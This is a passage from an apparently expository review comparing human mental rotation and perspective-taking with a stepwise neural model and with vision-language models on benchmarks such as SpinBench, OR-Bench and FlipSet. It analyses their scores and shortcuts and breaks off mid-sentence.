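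Suppose, for example, that both images show the seven-cube figure from the previous section, the first at 10 degrees and the second at 130, measured anticlockwise from above. A trial then runs as follows:

1. The encoder makes a grid from each image.
2. The transformer writes RRUUFF for the first grid, which lies in the quadrant from −45 to 45 degrees, and FFUULL for the second, which lies in the next quadrant.
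3. The decision network finds the strings one quadrant apart, and the program turns the second grid back by 90 degrees, to 40 degrees.
4. The transformer reads the turned grid and writes RRUUFF.
5. The strings now match, and the decision network answers "same".

If the second image had shown the mirrored figure, the transformer would have written LLUUFF in the fourth step, and the answer would have been "mirror". The two grids are still 30 degrees apart at the end, much as the figures were when people stopped turning them. A trial that reaches six turns without an answer counts as a failure.

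### Where the model matches people

Khazoum and colleagues tested the model on 58 figures that were not used to train any of its parts. It was about equally accurate on matching pairs (96.4 percent) and mirror images (95.9 percent). On matching pairs that it classified correctly, it made an average of 0.00 turns at 0 degrees, 0.71 at 60 degrees, and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees. People using the thumbstick also mostly made no turn at 0 degrees and one turn at the other angles, though their number of turns varied more.

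The quadrants almost entirely explain the model's average number of turns. Two views 60 degrees apart fall in the same quadrant a third of the time, so the model should need 0.67 turns on average. Views 120 or 180 degrees apart never share a quadrant, but a single turn of 90 or 180 degrees always brings them into the same one.

The model jumps from one angle to another without passing through the angles in between. If each turn takes a fixed time, its predicted response time still rises roughly linearly from 0 to 120 degrees, so a linear rise over that range doesn't rule out jumps. Beyond 120 degrees, the predicted time levels off, whereas people without the thumbstick keep slowing down.

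Khazoum and colleagues first suspected that people are slower at 180 degrees because they need more turns. People using the thumbstick did make more turns at 180 degrees than at 120, but at any given angle, trials with more turns did not take longer. The researchers now suggest that the brain takes longer to make a larger turn, perhaps because activity shifts step by step between neighbouring groups of neurons. That would be close to the gradual rotation that the model leaves out.

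The model also fails to predict which individual pairs people find hard. Two groups of participants had seen the same pairs, so Khazoum and colleagues could measure how much the groups' mistakes overlapped, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The groups scored 0.16 with each other, and the model scored 0.01 with one group and 0.08 with the other. People's mistakes follow only a weak shared pattern, and the model misses most of it.

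People can also compare many kinds of objects, while the model can only handle the kind of cube figures it was trained on. It needed thousands of pictures to learn those.

### Removing the parts one at a time

In a series of ablations, Khazoum and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model to see what it could no longer do.

| Version | Accuracy on new figures turned in depth |
|---|---|
| Full model | 96.1% |
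| Ordinary paired encoders | About 50% (chance) |
| No grid: transformer reads the image directly | Could not do the task |
| No transformer | 38.5% |
| Transformer reads the grid but writes no string | 90.7% |
| No turns | 97.0% |
| One-layer decision network, with turns | 96.1% |
| One-layer decision network, no turns | 86.2% |

The paired encoders are the most obvious design for a same-or-different task. The same encoder converts both images into vectors, and a classifier compares them. Khazoum and colleagues tried several standard encoders. All were nearly perfect on the figures they had trained on, even from new angles. On new figures, they succeeded when the turn stayed in the picture plane but fell to chance when it was in depth. The comparison with the full model is uneven because, for turns in depth, the paired encoders trained on 2,048 pairs with only the right answers to learn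 from, whereas the full model had 50,000 images, the correct strings and 38,400 pairs. The result shows that ordinary encoders do not learn the task from a small amount of data, but more data might help.

Without the grid, the transformer could not reliably write the strings, so the grid helps the network read a three-dimensional shape from a flat picture even before any rotation. The written string matters less, since the model still reached 90.7 percent when Khazoum and colleagues kept the half of the transformer that reads the grid and removed the half that writes the letters. The reading half had already learned to extract the information that the letters express.

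To test whether the model needed to rotate anything, Khazoum and colleagues trained the decision network to answer only "same" or "mirror" from the two original strings. This version, which reached 97.0 percent accuracy, also works on new figures. A lookup table would fail on those, so the network must have learned something more general about how the letters in two strings relate. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that its layers either imitate a rotation of the strings or have become invariant to rotation, and its accuracy is compatible with both.

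Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a network simulates rotation. Two networks with the same encoder and transformer score nearly the same on the same unfamiliar figures, though only one of them turns the grid. The number of turns distinguishes them, but it can be counted only because Khazoum and colleagues made turning a separate step.

Even the full model does not perform mental rotation as Aubret and Triesch define it. They reserve the term for a stepwise transformation along the path between two views, whereas this model rotates its representation by 90 or 180 degrees in one operation. It still transforms a spatial representation to match the changed state, so it is a simulation in the broader sense.

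### What rotation adds

Rotation helps when the decision network is small. With one layer instead of three, the version that rotates the grid keeps its accuracy of 96.1 percent, while the version without rotation falls to 86.2 percent.

The seven-cube figure suggests a possible reason. At the four quarter turns, its string ends in FF, LL, BB and RR, and so does the string of its mirror image. A network that can turn the grid can bring both figures into the same quadrant by comparing only the endings. It can then compare the beginnings, which are equal for the same figure and opposite for a mirror image. Without turning, a network has to consider both ends of both strings at once, for every combination of quadrants. The ten-cube figures are more complicated, but splitting the comparison into steps may help there too, since turning lets a small network do in two passes what a larger one does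 in one.

Khazoum and colleagues suggest another reason people might rotate objects, which is that they could learn the angle between two views by doing so. A detector that ignores orientation would lose this information. In their own model, however, the decision network computes the angle to the nearest quadrant before any rotation begins.

A clearer benefit of turning the grid is that the first part's decoder can then draw the object from its new angle. This would matter in a task that asks how an object will look after a turn, but a same-or-mirror test does not require it. The test does not require a turning grid either, because, as Khazoum and colleagues acknowledge, the model could apply its turns directly to the strings by exchanging letters.

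### Networks that match views without turning them

Some computer-vision systems rotate the photograph itself. They estimate how far it is tilted, turn it upright with ordinary image software, and then classify it. This works only for rotations in the picture plane, because turning a flat photograph can't reveal the far side of an object.

Other networks match objects across rotations in depth without rotating anything. In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people an image of an object and asked which of two other images showed the same object from a new viewpoint. The wrong choice was always a different object of the same category, such as another chair. People were right 89 percent of the time. Standard image classifiers, tested by comparing the similarity of their vectors for the images, were right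 about 70 percent of the time.

Networks trained on several views of each object did much better. One learned to give different views of an object similar vectors, an objective that favours invariance, and reached 86 percent. Another, a light field network, learned to draw an object from viewpoints it had not been shown, and reached 93 percent. O’Connell and colleagues compared its internal representations of the three pictures and took the closest match as its answer, so even this network drew nothing during the test. Versions of these networks trained on single views stayed below 60 percent.

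The advantage depended partly on familiar categories. When O'Connell and colleagues left all cars, planes or chairs out of training, accuracy on the missing category dropped markedly. On abstract shapes that were new to everyone, the best network was about as accurate as people (64 percent against 65), but it agreed with them on individual trials no more than it would have if its errors were random.

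Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a network trained to estimate depth and camera positions from several photographs of the same scene. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to find the odd one out. To get the network's answer, Bonnen and colleagues used its confidence in its depth estimates, which should be lower for a pair of images that show different objects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the network scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. The single-image encoder that supplies VGGT's input scored 28.5 by itself.

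As a counterpart to response time, Bonnen and colleagues also found, for each trial, the earliest of the network's 24 layers at which the correct answer appeared and stayed correct in every later layer. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer, and across groups of trials the correlation between layer and response time was 0.796. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation between single trials, so this figure overstates how closely layer and response time are related. With the network's confidence held constant, the correlation was 0.159, still statistically reliable.

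A later layer does not mean a larger rotation, because the odd object was a different shape, not a mirror image, and a network could find it by comparing parts. In the examples that Bonnen and colleagues examined, a middle layer linked points on one view of an object to the same parts in the other view, as a network that compares parts would. They caution that people and the network may find the same trials difficult without solving them in the same way.

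## How vision-language models judge rotated objects

In late 2024, leading vision-language models scored a little above chance on a multiple-choice version of Vandenberg and Kuse's mental rotation test. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) included it in SPACE, a set of tests of spatial ability. Each question showed a cube figure and four other pictures, one of which was the same figure from another angle, so guessing would get 25 percent right. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 33.3 percent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29.9 percent, and people got 78.5 percent.

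The three wrong choices were all rotated versions of a single alternate shape, so a solver could pick the right answer as the odd one out without looking at the original figure. This shortcut would have made high scores hard to interpret, but the models scored so low that they evidently had no reliable method of any kind. GPT-4o did somewhat better when a grid of characters replaced the picture (41.9 percent, compared with 90 percent for people), although those shapes were flat and rotated only in limited ways. A few months later, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reported that 13 models typically scored around chance on a set of spatial tasks that included mental rotation.

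Models have improved unevenly since then. The best ones from 2025 and early 2026 can recognise a familiar object from a new angle and notice that it has turned, and some can often identify how a car would look after a given turn. They are much worse at judging how far an object has turned.

### Letters turned in the picture plane

Budny and colleagues' same-or-mirror test uses easier rotations, in the picture plane, but its foils are stricter because every "different" pair shows a shape and its mirror image. The test combines 26 letter-like shapes with 36 orientations, ten degrees apart, and four arrangements of normal and mirrored versions, for a total of 3,744 pairs. Guessing gets half the answers right.

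Budny and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL, all from 2024 or 2025. The models averaged 56.7 percent correct, compared with 79.6 percent for people. Their accuracy dropped sharply beyond 75 degrees. On 100 difficult pairs with disparities of 90 degrees or more, they got 47.8 percent, no better than chance, which implies that they got roughly two thirds right at smaller angles. Writing out their reasoning first made almost no difference (56.9 percent over all angles). Models trained to reason at length (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) did little better, averaging 58.1 percent.

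An image tool made a large difference. Budny and colleagues gave the 100 difficult pairs to o3 in ChatGPT, where it could crop and rotate pictures, and it got 88.8 percent right, which they call near-perfect. People scored 75.2 percent on the difficult pairs.

Budny and colleagues attribute the models' errors to a lack of serial processing on images. That explanation fits both the drop in accuracy at larger angles and the tool's success, but so does view-matching. The two explanations predict different errors. A model that answers "same" when the pictures look alike and "mirror image" when they don't should call nearly every pair a mirror image at large angles, getting the mirror pairs right and the matching pairs wrong, for about 50 percent accuracy overall. A model that rotated the letter inaccurately should make mistakes on both kinds of pair. Budny and colleagues report only overall accuracy,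 so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Their explanation, a lack of serial processing, does account for more results than view-matching, because it also applies to counting. When objects lay apart and had different colours, so that a model could list them one by one in words, the reasoning models counted correctly 99.7 percent of the time. When objects of a single colour overlapped, they were right 43.9 percent of the time, the same as models that answered directly. A lack of serial processing may well limit these models in general, but the rotation results give no particular reason to prefer this explanation to view-matching.

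A solver who knows the letters can still use lookup as a shortcut, labeling each one as normal or reversed at any angle. The models can't have done this reliably, because their performance fell to chance at large angles.

### Choosing the view after a turn

Unlike the letter task, which shows both views, *SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the model has to work out a view it has not seen. The model gets a picture of an object and an instruction such as "the object spins 135 degrees clockwise", then chooses among four pictures of possible results, so guessing is right 25 percent of the time. In a companion task, the model sees an object before and after a turn and judges whether it turned clockwise or anticlockwise as seen from above, so guessing is right half the time.

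Zhang and colleagues tested 43 models and corrected the scores for chance. Converted back to approximate percentages, the results for three of the models and for people are as follows:

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | GPT-5 (2025) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the turned view: cars | 25 | 20 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| Choose the turned view: household objects | 25 | 25 | 66 | 59 | 75 |
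| Choose the turned view: computer-generated images | 25 | 23 | 36 | 42 | 94 |
| Clockwise or anticlockwise: cars | 50 | 50 | 51 | 75 | 100 |
| Clockwise or anticlockwise: household objects | 50 | 39 | 53 | 56 | 97 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score far above chance at choosing the rotated view of a car or a household object. No model tested in SPACE came close to that with cube figures. Most of the other 41 models stayed near chance. The car result probably comes from few questions, because the chance-corrected scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be with 20 four-choice questions.

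A model could also match rotated cars by reasoning in words, because it can name a car's front, back and sides. If the first picture shows the front and the car turns 180 degrees, the model could infer that the answer must show the back and look for the picture that fits, without rotating anything. Cube figures have no front or back, which may be one reason models find them harder. The test format also helps. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) points out that tests like SpinBench supply the candidate views, so a model only has to recognise the right one.

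The scores for direction are surprisingly low. If a chair faces the camera, a quarter turn clockwise and a quarter turn anticlockwise produce views that are mirror images of each other, because the chair's left and right halves match. Telling the directions apart is therefore much like rejecting a mirror foil. A model that detects that the chair is side-on, but not which way it points, would score at chance on direction. It could still do well at choosing the turned view if the wrong choices seldom included the opposite turn.

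Zhang and colleagues also showed models pictures of cars from different angles and asked which one was a different car. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this but at chance on both rotation tasks with cars, so difficulty recognizing objects across views does not explain its failure at rotation. The different car has different parts, so a model can find it using a representation that ignores orientation. Image quality does not seem to explain the failures either. When Zhang and colleagues retested open models on pictures with nearly ten times as many pixels, overall accuracy did not systematically improve.

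Reasoning in words had mixed effects. When Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a small NVIDIA model built for reasoning about the physical world, wrote out its reasoning, it got much better at saying which way an object had slid, but its scores for choosing a turned view hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, also stayed close to chance on household objects, at about 30 percent. Reasoning before answering therefore does not by itself explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

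### Predicting a turn and naming one

*Do Vision-Language Models Rotate in Mind?*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compares how models perform on a forward and a reverse reasoning task. In the forward task, the model is given a picture of a chain of 10 to 20 cubes and a description of two successive turns, and must pick the result from four pictures. In the reverse task, it is given pictures of the chain before and after the turns and must pick the description that matches them. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time on both tasks.

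People scored higher on the forward task (89.4 percent) than on the reverse task (75.1 percent). Every model scored higher on the reverse task. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29.8 percent on the forward task and 54.9 percent on the reverse, and GPT-4o got 24.7 and 43.1 percent. The researchers conclude that people simulate the rotation, which makes prediction natural, while models match patterns between descriptions and pictures.

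The forward task requires a model to compare five pictures and the reverse task only two, so models that struggle with many pictures at once would show the same gap. SpinBench also provides contrary evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at choosing the turned view of a car or household object but was at chance on the direction of a turn it had seen, while people found the direction easier. Prediction was thus harder for this model than for people in one benchmark and, relative to naming the turn, easier in the other. The order of difficulty probably depends on the details of each task, so it is weak evidence about whether a model simulates.

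The submission also draws a stronger conclusion from the models' errors than they support. The wrong pictures in the forward task show the chain turned in the wrong order, about the wrong axis or by the wrong angle, and none is a mirror foil. About 47 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had the wrong order or axis, which the researchers interpret as a failure to understand that the order of turns matters. But order and axis account for two of the four choices, so a model that guessed would pick one of them half the time. GPT-4o's answers also look like guesses, with 24.7 percent correct, 30.3 percent with the wrong angle and 45 percent with the wrong order or axis.

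A simpler task in the same benchmark used flat shapes such as an L on a grid, with instructions like "rotate 315 degrees clockwise, then move three squares right". Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right result 47.2 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for people. Of the three wrong choices, one had the wrong orientation and two had the right orientation in the wrong place. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong orientation only 6.7 percent of the time, so most of its mistakes came from the move, not the turn.

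Even this does not show that the model rotated the L, because three of the four choices share the correct orientation and the model could reject the fourth as the odd one out. In a good test of rotation, the wrong choices should differ from one another as much as they differ from the right answer.

### Judging how far an object has turned

A more recent benchmark measures rotation itself more closely. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, used photographs of 73 household objects on a turntable, taken every five degrees, and left out objects such as vases that look the same from all sides. Their benchmark, OR-Bench, has eight tasks and 2,109 questions. They tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Later models may do better. The table gives scores on six of the tasks in percent:

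| Question | Chance | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.4 (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3 | 42.0 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees? | 33.3 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Which of two pairs turned farther, or are they equal? | 33.3 | 49.4 | 56.4 | 72.1 |
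| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 25 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

Getting the near-perfect scores in the first row only requires checking whether the two pictures are identical, because when the object has not turned, both are the same photograph. Accuracy falls sharply when the question is about the size of the turn. The score for predicting the turned view rose by one percentage point, or two questions out of 192, in the almost two years between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

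Wang and colleagues found that models asked to name the angle answer 0, 90 or 180 degrees too often. These are three of nine equally common angles, so a perfect model would give one of them a third of the time. Three open models they examined closely did so between 92 and nearly 100 percent of the time, mostly answering 90. GPT-5.4 did so 68.9 percent of the time. The three open models still gave almost nothing but these angles without the pictures, so the bias does not come from the images.

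This habit explains why four of the 12 models scored exactly 22.2 percent. The test has 27 questions for each angle, so a model that recognises every unturned pair and answers "90 degrees" to everything else gets the 27 unturned pairs and the 27 quarter turns right, or 54 of 243 questions. That is twice the chance level, but a model can reach it without any idea of how far an object has turned. People made a different kind of mistake, such as confusing 30 degrees with 45, which suggests that they could estimate the angle roughly but not exactly.

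The task in the last row of the table is the closest to mental rotation. The model reads how far and in which direction to turn an object, then picks the result from four pictures of that object. Wang and colleagues made all four by turning the object in the stated direction, so none shows an equal turn the other way. For a chair seen from the front, that missing view would be the mirror image of the right answer. A model therefore needs only a rough sense of how far the object should turn, yet GPT-5.4 scored 37.5 percent.

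GPT-5, an older model, got about 59 percent on a similar task with household objects in SpinBench, which drew its pictures from the same collection. One possible reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so models had almost no room to reason in writing. GPT-5.4 might do better with a higher limit. The questions also used different objects, angles and wrong answer choices. But when Wang and colleagues asked three smaller open models to reason in writing, the average score over all eight tasks rose by less than one point for two of them and fell by about three points for the third.

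### Matching blocks between two views

Everyday objects have handles, labels and wheels that a model can match between pictures. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using stacks of identical items, such as cubes or soup cans. In its July 2026 rotation task, the model sees two views of the same stack, 90 or 180 degrees apart, and has to count the items visible only in the second. It has to work out which items in the two views are the same, but it does not have to imagine the rotation, because it is given both views.

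At 90 degrees, the eight models scored between 3.5 percent (GLM-4.6V-Flash) and 40.1 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.8 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 35.1 percent. People scored only 46.4 percent, so the best models seem close to human performance. At 180 degrees the scores were similar, with 36.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.8 percent for people.

The results are very different when the question is multiple-choice. Rim and colleagues showed five coloured versions of the stack and asked which highlighted the right blocks. One wrong version left out a single correct block, another highlighted the blocks visible from both sides, and the other two highlighted random blocks. Guessing would score 20 percent. At 90 degrees, people scored 96.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.7, Gemini 3 Pro 29.8 and GPT-5.4 22.3.

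People evidently understand how the two views fit together, and their low scores on the counting version probably come from miscounting, since one missed block makes the answer wrong. The models' counting scores are harder to trust. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a very small model, gave the correct count 25.7 percent of the time but scored at chance on the multiple-choice version, so it may have been giving numbers that are often right. If answering that way scores about 25 percent, GPT-5.4's 35.1 percent is less impressive than it looks, and its near-chance multiple-choice score is probably a better measure of whether it can fit the two views together.

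A model could also use a rule instead of matching individual blocks, at least at 180 degrees. A block with nothing on top is often visible from both sides, while a covered block shows only its sides, which usually face one camera or the other. Counting the covered blocks in the second view would therefore often give nearly the right number. The rule is harder to exploit in Rim and colleagues' multiple-choice version, because the model has to find particular blocks and not just a total.

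Rotating a stack also seems to be a separate skill from understanding it. Qwen3.5-27B was the best of the eight models at counting all the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones, but second to last at comparing the two views at 90 degrees.

### Length of reasoning

For models that reason in writing, the closest counterpart of the human response-time curve would be a graph of how much they write at each angle. Budny and colleagues could have drawn one, since they gave three reasoning models pairs at 36 orientations, but they report only accuracy. Wang and colleagues could not have done so for their main results because they limited models to 32 tokens.

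An increase in text length with rotation angle would be most informative on questions that a model answers correctly. At large angles, the models that Budny and colleagues tested were guessing, so longer text might reflect only repeated failed attempts. Comparing rotations in the picture plane with rotations in depth, as Shepard and Metzler did with people, would also help.

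## How vision-language models judge what another viewer sees

Judging what someone else sees takes more than rotating an object, because the model must first find the other viewer in the picture and work out which way they face.

Benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 found that most models could not judge what another viewer sees. *Seeing Through Their Eyes* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2024) showed 12 models photographs of Lego scenes and of people facing walls of dots, and asked what the figure or person could see. The models averaged 83 percent on control questions, such as whether the picture contained a cat, but only about 54 percent on the perspective questions, where guessing would score 50 percent. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) recreated Piaget's mountain task with groups of cans and a doll, and none of the 37 models tested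 scored above chance. *Walk a mile in my shoes!* (Zhou, Linsley and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 300 image networks, which judged depth about as well as people but were significantly worse at perspective-taking. In *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2024), GPT-4o got most Level 1 questions right but failed at Level 2 once the person in the picture faced about 90 degrees or more away from the camera's direction. That experiment used one model and only 16 pictures per task.

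### The Rotating Figure Task

Prunty and colleagues built a much larger version, the Rotating Figure Task. The model is shown a picture, taken from above, of a person in the middle of a room. The floor has a symbol on it that reads differently upside down, such as a 6 or a p. The angular disparity is 0 degrees when the person faces the top of the picture, so that the person's left is also the picture's left, and 180 degrees when the person faces the bottom.

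Prunty and colleagues generated 15,000 pictures, 3,000 for each of five conditions:

| Condition | Questions |
|---|---|
| Control 1 | Which symbol does the picture show? Is it on the left or right of the picture? |
| Control 2 | What colour is the wall in front of the person? Which side of the picture is in front of them? |
| Test 1 (Level 1) | Can the person see the symbol? Is it in front of them or behind them? |
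| Test 2 (Level 2) | Which symbol does the person see? Is it on their left or right? |
| Test 3 (Level 2, combined) | There are two symbols. Which one does the person see on their left (or right)? |

Each model answered every question separately, 27,000 in all. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. All four could write out their reasoning before answering. The instructions also included a reminder that a number might look like a 6 or a 9 depending on the viewing angle.

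In pilot tests, models had trouble telling which way a person seen from above was facing, so Prunty and colleagues added an arrow along the person's line of sight. The arrow shows the direction but gives no clue to where the symbol is or how it looks.

Even with the arrow, the models correctly named the side of the picture that the person faced only 61 to 75 percent of the time, though they read upright symbols correctly 82 to 91 percent of the time. Some of those errors are excusable, since a person facing a corner could be said to face either of two walls. Excluding pictures in which the person faced within ten degrees of a corner raised the scores to 68 to 84 percent. A model can therefore fail the later tests because it misreads the person's direction, before it has to work out how anything looks from another viewpoint.

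Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, found the same weakness with 144 pictures of a single Lego figure and a single object. The nine models they tested could usually give the compass direction from the figure to the object, taking the top of the picture as north (80 to 99 percent correct). They were much worse at saying which way the figure faced (30 to 73 percent), and some models' answers hardly depended on its pose. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always answered "west", and GPT-4-Turbo mostly answered "east". GPT-4o was the best both at this task and at saying where the object lay from the figure's viewpoint, but it got only 59 percent right on the viewpoint task.

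### Accuracy by angle

On the Level 1 questions, o3 scored between 74 and 79 percent at every angle. The other reasoning model, o4-mini, scored 97 to 99 percent when the person faced roughly up or down the picture, but 81 to 84 percent at the angles in between. GPT-4o scored between 67 and 79 percent. GPT-4o-mini was close to chance on whether the symbol was in front or behind.

The Level 2 results vary much more with angle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

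| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which symbol does the person see? | GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| | GPT-4o | 31 | 28 | 34 | 54 |
| | o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| | o3 | 60 | 37 | 33 | 72 |
| On the person's left or right? | GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 53 | 43 | 25 |
| | GPT-4o | 78 | 59 | 44 | 19 |
| | o4-mini | 86 | 66 | 63 | 80 |
| | o3 | 61 | 56 | 50 | 66 |
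| Which of two symbols is on their left (or right)? | GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| | GPT-4o | 75 | 42 | 17 | 2 |
| | o4-mini | 80 | 47 | 25 | 28 |
| | o3 | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |

GPT-4o-mini shows the egocentric default most clearly. It usually answers correctly when the person shares the camera's orientation and almost never when the person faces the other way. GPT-4o does the same on the left-right question. Its scores at opposite ends of the row add up to about 100 percent, as expected if it reports which side of the picture the symbol is on. Flipping a picture top to bottom leaves the symbol on the same side of the picture but reverses the person's left and right, so the same answer goes from correct to wrong.

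The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini show a different pattern on the single-symbol questions, doing best at the smallest and largest angles and worst in between. A model that rotated its representation step by step should instead do worst at 180 degrees, as people do. Prunty and colleagues attribute the pattern to mirroring rules such as swapping left and right.

### How well a swap rule fits

The layout of the pictures makes this idea easy to test. In the Level 2 conditions, the symbol is always within 30 degrees of straight ahead for the person. If the person faces the right-hand edge, a symbol on their left is a little above the middle of the picture and one on their right is a little below it, but both are in the right half. A model that reports the picture's side therefore always answers "right", while a model that swaps sides always answers "left", and each is correct half the time.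 The same is true at every disparity between 30 and 150 degrees, so any rule that uses only the picture's left and right should score about 50 percent in the two middle columns.

That is close to o3's scores (56 and 50 percent). But o4-mini scored 66 and 63 percent, which is too high for such a rule alone. It may sometimes have used a more detailed rule, such as "if the person faces right, the top of the picture is on their left", or it may have transformed the scene in some other way.

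Part of o4-mini's dip probably has a cause other than swapping left and right. Its accuracy also fell by about 15 points at the same angles when the question was whether the symbol was in front of the person or behind them, which doesn't depend on left and right. That drop was larger for people facing right than for people facing left, which neither a swap rule nor a mental rotation would predict. A simpler explanation is that o4-mini sometimes misread which way the person was facing.

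The questions about which symbol the person sees are better evidence that a model is using a rule. The equivalent shortcut here is to turn every symbol upside down, which doesn't work for a symbol lying on its side. On these questions, o3's accuracy was 60 percent at one end of the range of angles, 72 percent at the other and only 33 to 37 percent in between. Trouble reading the person's direction cannot easily explain this dip, because o3's Level 1 scores hardly changed with angle.

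Three of the four models were also better at naming the symbol when the person faced the opposite way from the camera than when both shared an orientation. A method based on rotation should work best with a shared orientation, because the model only has to read the symbol as it appears. GPT-4o read the symbol correctly 91 percent of the time in the control condition, but only 31 percent of the time when the person and camera shared an orientation. A model that turns symbols upside down too readily would make this mistake, and the reminder about 6 and 9 in the instructions may have encouraged it.

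Leonard and colleagues had already prompted GPT-4o with the swap rule, telling it to check whether the person faced the camera and, if so, to reverse the camera's left and right. Accuracy improved at 180 degrees but not at angles between 90 and 180. This result alone shows only that GPT-4o can follow the rule when given it. Prunty and colleagues found that reasoning models show a similar pattern without being told to swap left and right.

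Leonard and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o often read sideways letters and numbers as "E" or "0" when the question did not list the possible answers. A sideways M or 6 looks roughly like that to the camera, so the model was evidently describing the picture without rotating the symbol to the person's viewpoint.

### Two symbols at once

The combined condition is the hardest because the model has to choose the correct symbol and then read it from the person's side. Suppose the person faces the bottom of the picture, with a 6 on the picture's left and an m on its right. The symbol on the person's left is the m, which looks like a w to them, so the correct answer is "w". A model that answers from the camera's position gives "6". If it turns the symbol upside down but doesn't swap the sides, it answers "9", and if it swaps the sides but doesn't turn the symbol, it answers "m". A model that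 guessed among these four answers would score 25 percent.

At the largest disparities, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 2 percent. Random guessing would have scored much higher, so the models must have consistently given a wrong answer, most likely the camera's view.

The reasoning models answered both questions correctly less often than expected from their scores on each one. At the largest disparities, o3 was right about a symbol's appearance 72 percent of the time and about its side 66 percent of the time. If the two were independent, it should have got both right 47 percent of the time, but it did so 31 percent of the time. For o4-mini, the expected score was about 46 percent and the actual score was 28 percent.

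One reason may be that a second symbol makes the models rely more on the camera's view. When the person shared the camera's orientation, GPT-4o scored 75 percent with two symbols, compared with 31 percent for naming a single symbol. It seems to have stopped turning symbols upside down, which would raise its score when the two views agree but lower it when they differ. Prunty and colleagues describe the reasoning models as falling to about chance when the views differed greatly, but these models were not necessarily guessing. A mixture of correct answers and camera-view answers could also give a score near 25 percent.

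### FlipSet

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* tests only 180-degree rotations, the one case where a flipping rule is enough. Its benchmark, FlipSet, uses photographs of a white card printed with a string of characters. The camera is on one side of the card and a plush monkey is on the other, and the model is asked what the monkey sees on the card.

There are 28 strings, from single letters to groups of four characters. To get the right answer, a model has to reverse the order of the characters and turn each one upside down, so "pond" becomes "puod". For a card that reads "81", the four choices are:

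- 18, the correct answer
- 81, the camera's view
- 78, which resembles the correct answer
- 87, an unrelated string

Each string appears with the choices in 12 different orders, so a preference for a particular position, such as the first, cannot affect the result much. This makes 336 questions per model.

The researchers tested 103 publicly available models with 1 to 90 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 8.96 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The median was 5.36 percent, the best model scored 33.9 percent, and 91 percent of the models scored below chance. About 83 percent of the wrong answers repeated the camera's view. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 75.88 percent, but the full breakdown shows that 75.88 percent is the share of all answers.

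A score far below chance is more informative than a score at chance. A model that could not read the card or interpret the question would spread its answers over the four choices and get about a quarter right. To score 5 percent, a model must consistently pick a wrong answer, and it could not pick the camera's string so often without reading the card. Gao and colleagues made the same argument about their own benchmark, where models also scored below chance. The argument is stronger for FlipSet because its choices show which wrong answer the models picked most often.

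This also means a higher score does not always indicate more ability. OpenFlamingo-9B scored 25.6 percent and chose the camera's view only 17.6 percent of the time, which is close to what random answers would give. Its score was still higher than the three Qwen models' average of 17.3 percent, although those models could read the card well enough to repeat it.

Reasoning in words did not reliably improve the models' answers. One model, deepseek-vl2, wrote that the monkey was looking at the back of the card "but the number doesn't change", and chose 81.

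### Whether models fail to combine two skills

To find out why models fail, the researchers gave 24 of them two simpler tasks with the same pictures. In one, the models had to say whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's. In the other, they had to say how the string would look after a half-turn, with no mention of what the monkey sees. The models averaged 90.4 percent correct on comparing the views, 26.1 percent on the rotation, and 10.3 percent on the full task.

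The paper concludes that models have both skills but cannot combine them. Its argument is that if they could, their accuracy on the full task would be roughly the product of their other two scores, and 22 of the 24 models fell below that. On average, though, the models had hardly any skill at rotation to combine, since their score of 26.1 percent is about what guessing gives.

The comparison also treats lucky guesses on the rotation task as skill. Suppose a model can really rotate a fraction k of the strings and guesses among four choices on the rest. Its score s is then

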